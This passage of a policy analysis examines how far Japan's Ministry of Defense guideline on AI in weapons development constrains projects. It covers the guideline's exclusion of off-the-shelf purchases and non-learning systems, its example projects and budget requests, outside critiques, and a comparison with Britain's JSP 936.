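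Members of the Diet are already asking about those details. On 1 December the Communist lawmaker Yamazoe Taku cited press reports that over-reliance on an American AI command system had led to a mistaken strike on a school during the US attack on Iran. He asked who would take responsibility if the Self-Defense Forces gave a wrong order or took a wrong action while using AI. *自衛隊指揮ＡＩ導入やめよ*, in the party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata (2026), reports that a ministry official, Nakano, replied that the ministry would continue to consider the matter. B-1 requires project staff to answer part of that question for every AI-equipped system they develop, by defining the operator's responsibility during design.

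## How much does the Guideline constrain?

The Guideline lets Japan's Ministry of Defense stop a weapon project at the concept stage, but only if the ministry is developing the weapon itself. Under its 2026 plans, the ministry would buy much of its new uncrewed equipment ready-made, and several of its AI projects began before the Guideline existed.

### Outside assessments

The Japan Times questioned the objectivity of reviews that ministry officials conduct themselves. It also pointed out that the Guideline's effect depends on how much AI data companies disclose when that data involves their intellectual property.

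Suppose the company that trained the armed boat's AI gives reviewers its test results but keeps the training images secret. The reviewers could see that the AI sometimes mistakes trawlers for patrol craft, but they could not tell whether the training images caused the errors. B-4 calls for documentation, but the Guideline gives reviewers no express power to demand it. As the customer, the ministry would have to require disclosure in the contract or refuse to approve the design. That should work with a Japanese firm that relies on the ministry for development funding. A foreign company that already sells the same product to several armed forces would have less reason to agree.

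According to Asia Business Daily, the Asahi Shimbun saw the rules both as a standard for managing risk and as a sign that Japan intends to promote AI in weapons development. The ministry openly states the second aim. The Asahi's reading still adds to the worry about officials reviewing their own ministry's work, because the ministry wants to move quickly. In September 2026 it published an analysis of the war between Iran and the US-Israeli side. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026), the ministry concluded that the Self-Defense Forces must not fall behind the speed of American decision-making, and an official warned that cooperation would otherwise be difficult. The ministry still wanted humans to stay involved, but reviewers who rejected a promising concept would be slowing down their own ministry.

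In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning*, Hinata-Yamaguchi (2026), a security scholar at Tokyo International University, finds three purposes in the Guideline. The first is to show that Japan follows international and domestic discussions on the ethics of military AI. The second is to reassure universities and companies, some of which avoid defense work because of the pacifist constitution, fear of militarism or an expectation of strict regulation. The third, after Chinese hacking of Japan's defense network, is to persuade allies that Japan can keep AI systems secure, though he calls the guidelines "no silver bullet" for this.

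The third purpose has little support in the text, where the only related item is whether a project has considered security measures for its AI. Hinata-Yamaguchi describes whom the ministry wants to convince but does not examine whether the reviews could stop a project. He does note elsewhere in the brief that the Self-Defense Forces struggle to recruit information technology specialists and that Japan as a whole is short of software engineers. The technical review depends on ministry staff who understand AI, so the same shortage could limit how closely they examine each project.

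Other critics object to military AI in general. *“温水煮青蛙” 日本渐进式布局军用AI暗藏多重风险* (China Central Television, 2026) quotes the Communist lawmaker Daimon Mikishi, who warned that an AI system the government plans to buy would not itself be bound by Japan's defense-only policy and could lead to pre-emptive attacks. This objection concerns when Japan may use force, which the Guideline is not meant to settle.

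The same report quotes Meng Mingming, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who suspects Japan of using rescue and patrol robots to test technology that it could later arm. He does not discuss the Guideline, and his accusation about Japan's motives is speculative. But Japan could do what he describes, because the Guideline has no explicit rule on reclassifying a low-risk robot that someone later arms.

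### The four example projects

Japan's Ministry of Defense illustrated its summary of the Guideline with four projects, most of which had started too early for the full procedure to apply. The ministry dates the projects by fiscal year, which in Japan runs from April to March.

| Project | Fiscal years | Position when the Guideline appeared in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-endurance underwater vehicle | 2019–2024 | Finished in March 2025 |
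| AI for unmanned aircraft | 2022–2027 | Under way |
| Combat support vessel | 2024–2030 | Under way |
| Unmanned ground vehicle system | 2025–2027 | Due to start in the fiscal year that had begun in April |

The legal and policy review is supposed to come before a project starts. Only the ground vehicle system could have had its review first, and only if the ministry did not begin work on it in the first two months of the fiscal year.

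The Guideline can still affect the other projects in progress, because the ministry promised to consider existing projects individually. The combat support vessel could benefit most, since work on it continues until March 2031 and technical reviewers could examine its design and tests in the normal way. A late legal review would be harder to act on, because cancelling the project would mean abandoning years of work.

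### Weapons bought ready-made

A larger gap is that the Guideline covers only research and development, so a weapon the ministry buys off the shelf goes through neither review, however much AI it contains.

In its budget request for fiscal 2027, *令和９年度概算要求の概要* (2026), the ministry wants ¥36.3 billion for small attack drones that circle in the air and quickly destroy people or vehicles. It also wants to buy drones that ships can launch against enemy vessels. These drones sound much like the munition in the previous section. The request does not specify how much of the targeting AI would do or whether an operator would approve each strike, which reviewers would have to ask if these were development projects.

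The table compares some of the plans. The ministry left many items wholly or partly unpriced because the government is revising its three main security documents by the end of 2026. The amounts are therefore minimums.

| Planned equipment | Source | Would the Guideline apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Small attack drones, ¥36.3 billion | Purchase | No |
| Ship-launched attack drones, unpriced | Purchase | No |
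| Decision support for the Joint Operations Command, unpriced | Existing foreign technology | Probably not to the foreign technology |
| Low-cost long-range missiles, unpriced | Domestic development and foreign purchase | Only to the domestic missile, if it uses machine learning |
| Drones that fly with the next fighter, ¥9.7 billion | Research and development | Yes |
| Small general-purpose ground vehicle, ¥9.5 billion | Development | Yes, if it uses machine learning |

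The ministry wants to develop a low-cost missile in Japan and also buy a foreign one, which would be available sooner. Oddly, if both used the same kind of AI to find targets, only the Japanese missile would go to review.

Short deadlines also favor purchases. The ministry plans to build a layered coastal defense of uncrewed systems, called SHIELD, during fiscal 2027. Its briefing *防衛力の変革の方向性②／同志国との連携* (2026) reports that the fiscal 2026 draft budget included ¥100.1 billion for uncrewed systems. SHIELD can draw on research, trials and purchases, but a weapon that is only a concept today is unlikely to be ready by the end of fiscal 2027, in March 2028.

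Far larger purchases may follow. According to China Central Television, which cited unnamed people involved, a draft of Japan's next defense buildup plan includes buying about 52,000 uncrewed systems between fiscal 2027 and 2031. These include about 10,000 long-range drones for attacking targets on land, 1,300 anti-ship drones, 7,500 surveillance drones, 1,200 ground vehicles, 200 underwater vehicles and more than 30 surface vessels. These categories add up to about 20,000, and the broadcaster does not explain the rest. It puts the cost of the AI and uncrewed programs at about ¥7 trillion, six times the current plan, with the funding still unsettled. The figures deserve some caution because they describe a draft and come through Chinese state media hostile to Japan's military expansion.

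The number of reviews depends on how many designs the ministry develops, not how many drones it orders. If it developed one model and ordered 10,000, reviewers would examine a single design. The Guideline would not require any review if the ministry bought a finished model, even in the same quantity.

Japan's Ministry of Defense gives a partial answer in the Guideline, where it also rules out *introducing* equipment that international or domestic law does not permit it to use. This covers purchases. Kurosaki Masahiro (2022), in *科学技術・イノベーションと国際安全保障法制*, explains that Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it. Japan is a party to the protocol, so the attack drones need a legal assessment even though they fall outside the Guideline.

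This closes much of the gap for A-1, the test of legality, but less of it for A-2, because Article 36 does not require anyone to apply Japan's policy against fully autonomous lethal weapons. Buying and using such a weapon would contradict Japan's position that no country should do so. That is a political restraint, and probably a strong one, but it does not require a reviewer to check. Neither Article 36 nor the political restraint replaces the technical tests on operator training, bias and safety.

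### Command software and hand-written rules

Software that proposes targets should go to review if the ministry develops it, but the two most relevant Japanese systems could both avoid the full procedure.

One is the decision-support system for the Joint Operations Command, which is meant to help select targets and show commanders the current situation. The ministry wants to get it into service early by using existing foreign technology, while also strengthening Japanese technology. Adapting the system to Japanese data and equipment might count as development, but the Guideline does not specify how much adaptation would qualify.

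The other is Japanese. Japan's Defense Science and Technology Board reports that the Joint Staff and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries began designing new command software in fiscal 2024, and that it is due to enter operation at the end of fiscal 2026. The project therefore predates the Guideline, and the ministry would have to decide case by case how to treat it. The board wants Japan to develop and manage such systems itself because they are central to national defense. That would also bring more of them under the Guideline, although the board does not make this argument.

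The definition of AI leaves another gap. A munition that attacks any radar transmitting on a frequency its engineers listed would choose its own target after launch, but it would fall outside the Guideline if it didn't use machine learning. Kurosaki notes that armed forces already use homing missiles that need no human control after launch, so this sort of autonomy is not new.

This gap probably matters less than the one for purchases. According to the board, Anduril's general-purpose drones use proven conventional algorithms to fly and avoid collisions, but a machine-learning model to recognize images. A weapon that has to tell a patrol craft from a trawler by sight will usually need machine learning too, so the Guideline would apply if the ministry developed such a weapon. Hand-written rules are more practical when the target gives off a simple signal, as a radar does.

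### Where the Guideline has force

Cancellation after the legal and policy review is a real sanction. It comes before engineers have built anything, when stopping costs the least and the fewest people have a stake in continuing.

The drones that will fly with Japan's next fighter could be an important test of how much the Guideline constrains. The Defense Science and Technology Board describes this class of aircraft as making autonomous decisions to attack in coordination with a crewed plane. In April 2026, the Board reported that Japan was still studying concepts, including with several domestic companies. The ministry now wants to begin full-scale research and development, so the legal and policy review should be happening about now.

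The Guideline's effect on the drones will depend heavily on how the ministry classifies them. Under the budget request, they would have deception and electronic warfare functions and make decisions autonomously. A project office might try to classify such a drone as low-risk because jamming a radar does not destroy it, but the sorting question concerns the whole system that the equipment belongs to. If the drone's AI also influences what the fighter attacks, the project should go to review, and reviewers could then ask which decisions remain with the pilot.

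The ministry does not have to cancel a project after a poor technical review, but the repeated reviews add some pressure by giving reviewers several chances to object before the forces receive the equipment.

The reviews may be hard to fit into the faster development that the ministry wants. Its March briefing notes that forces in Ukraine send data from the front to developers, who update uncrewed systems very quickly, and it calls for a "Rapid Innovation Cycle" in Japan. The budget request includes a similar scheme for start-ups, in which units would try out new technology while the companies improve it. The Guideline encourages trials of this kind, but its milestones suit a project that moves in order from design to testing to operation. The published text has no rule for deciding which changes require another review, which reviewers would need if a company changed the drone's AI every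 two weeks.

Kurosaki argued in 2022, before the Guideline existed, that a legal review before deployment is not enough for a weapon that learns, because data from use will keep changing it. He cited a proposal that Japan and five other governments made that year, which called for attention to a weapon's entire life cycle. The Guideline's four milestones improve on a single early review, but the last one comes just before operation begins. The monitoring in the Defense AI Vision would have to cover the rest of the life cycle.

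Predictable rules can constrain companies as well as attract them. A firm that reads A-2 has little reason to spend money on a lethal weapon with no human role, so the ban could work even if reviewers never reject a project. The effect is probably strongest for extreme designs, since the Guideline is vague about how much human judgment it requires.

### The British comparison

Britain's rules cover much more than Japan's Guideline. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936, applies from before the concept stage until disposal. It covers equipment that the ministry develops or buys for a specific defense need, including tools that suggest courses of action or assign tasks. Its definition of AI is also broad enough to include expert systems, which apply rules written by people. The Australian Department of Defence's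 *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) also covers deployment, use and decommissioning.

The difference is clearest when a military buys a civilian drone. Under JSP 936, British staff must identify how military conditions differ from those the drone was designed for, then test whether its AI performs worse in them. The Japanese Guideline has no equivalent requirement because it does not cover such purchases.

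JSP 936, the British directive, is also worded more forcefully than the Guideline. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements, whereas the Guideline is guidance that project staff should comply with. But British staff may tailor requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the added risk. The directive's cover note calls it an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

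Japan is firmer than the UK about what it will refuse to build. Under the Guideline, failing Requirement A ends a project. JSP 936 contains no list of unacceptable systems, because the UK ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system works rather than what it does. The ministry accepts that a concept might be impossible to fix, but thinks it much more likely that developers could find a responsible way to deliver it. The British rules are much more demanding for a purchased attack drone, while the Japanese rules are clearer on a proposal to develop a lethal weapon without human involvement.

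### Evidence that the ministry applies it

There is no readily available public record of a completed review, or of a project that the ministry changed or cancelled because of the Guideline. The ministry's March 2026 briefing on uncrewed systems does not mention the Guideline, and neither does the AI section of the fiscal 2027 budget request.

The best indication of progress comes from an April 2026 report by the Defense Science and Technology Board, an advisory body close to the ministry. The board wrote that rule-making for AI in equipment had only just begun, and it urged the ministry to apply the Guideline thoroughly. The report is not an official statement of the ministry's views, but the board evidently thought that practice still needed strengthening ten months after the Guideline was published.

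The lack of public cases does not show that the reviews are failing. Military projects are often secret, and a concept that reviewers reject before a project starts may never appear in a budget. This secrecy also makes it impossible to tell a strict review from a formality. Tender documents could provide better evidence without revealing much about a weapon. To enforce the requirements on data and accountability, the ministry would have to pass them on to companies, most obviously through contracts.
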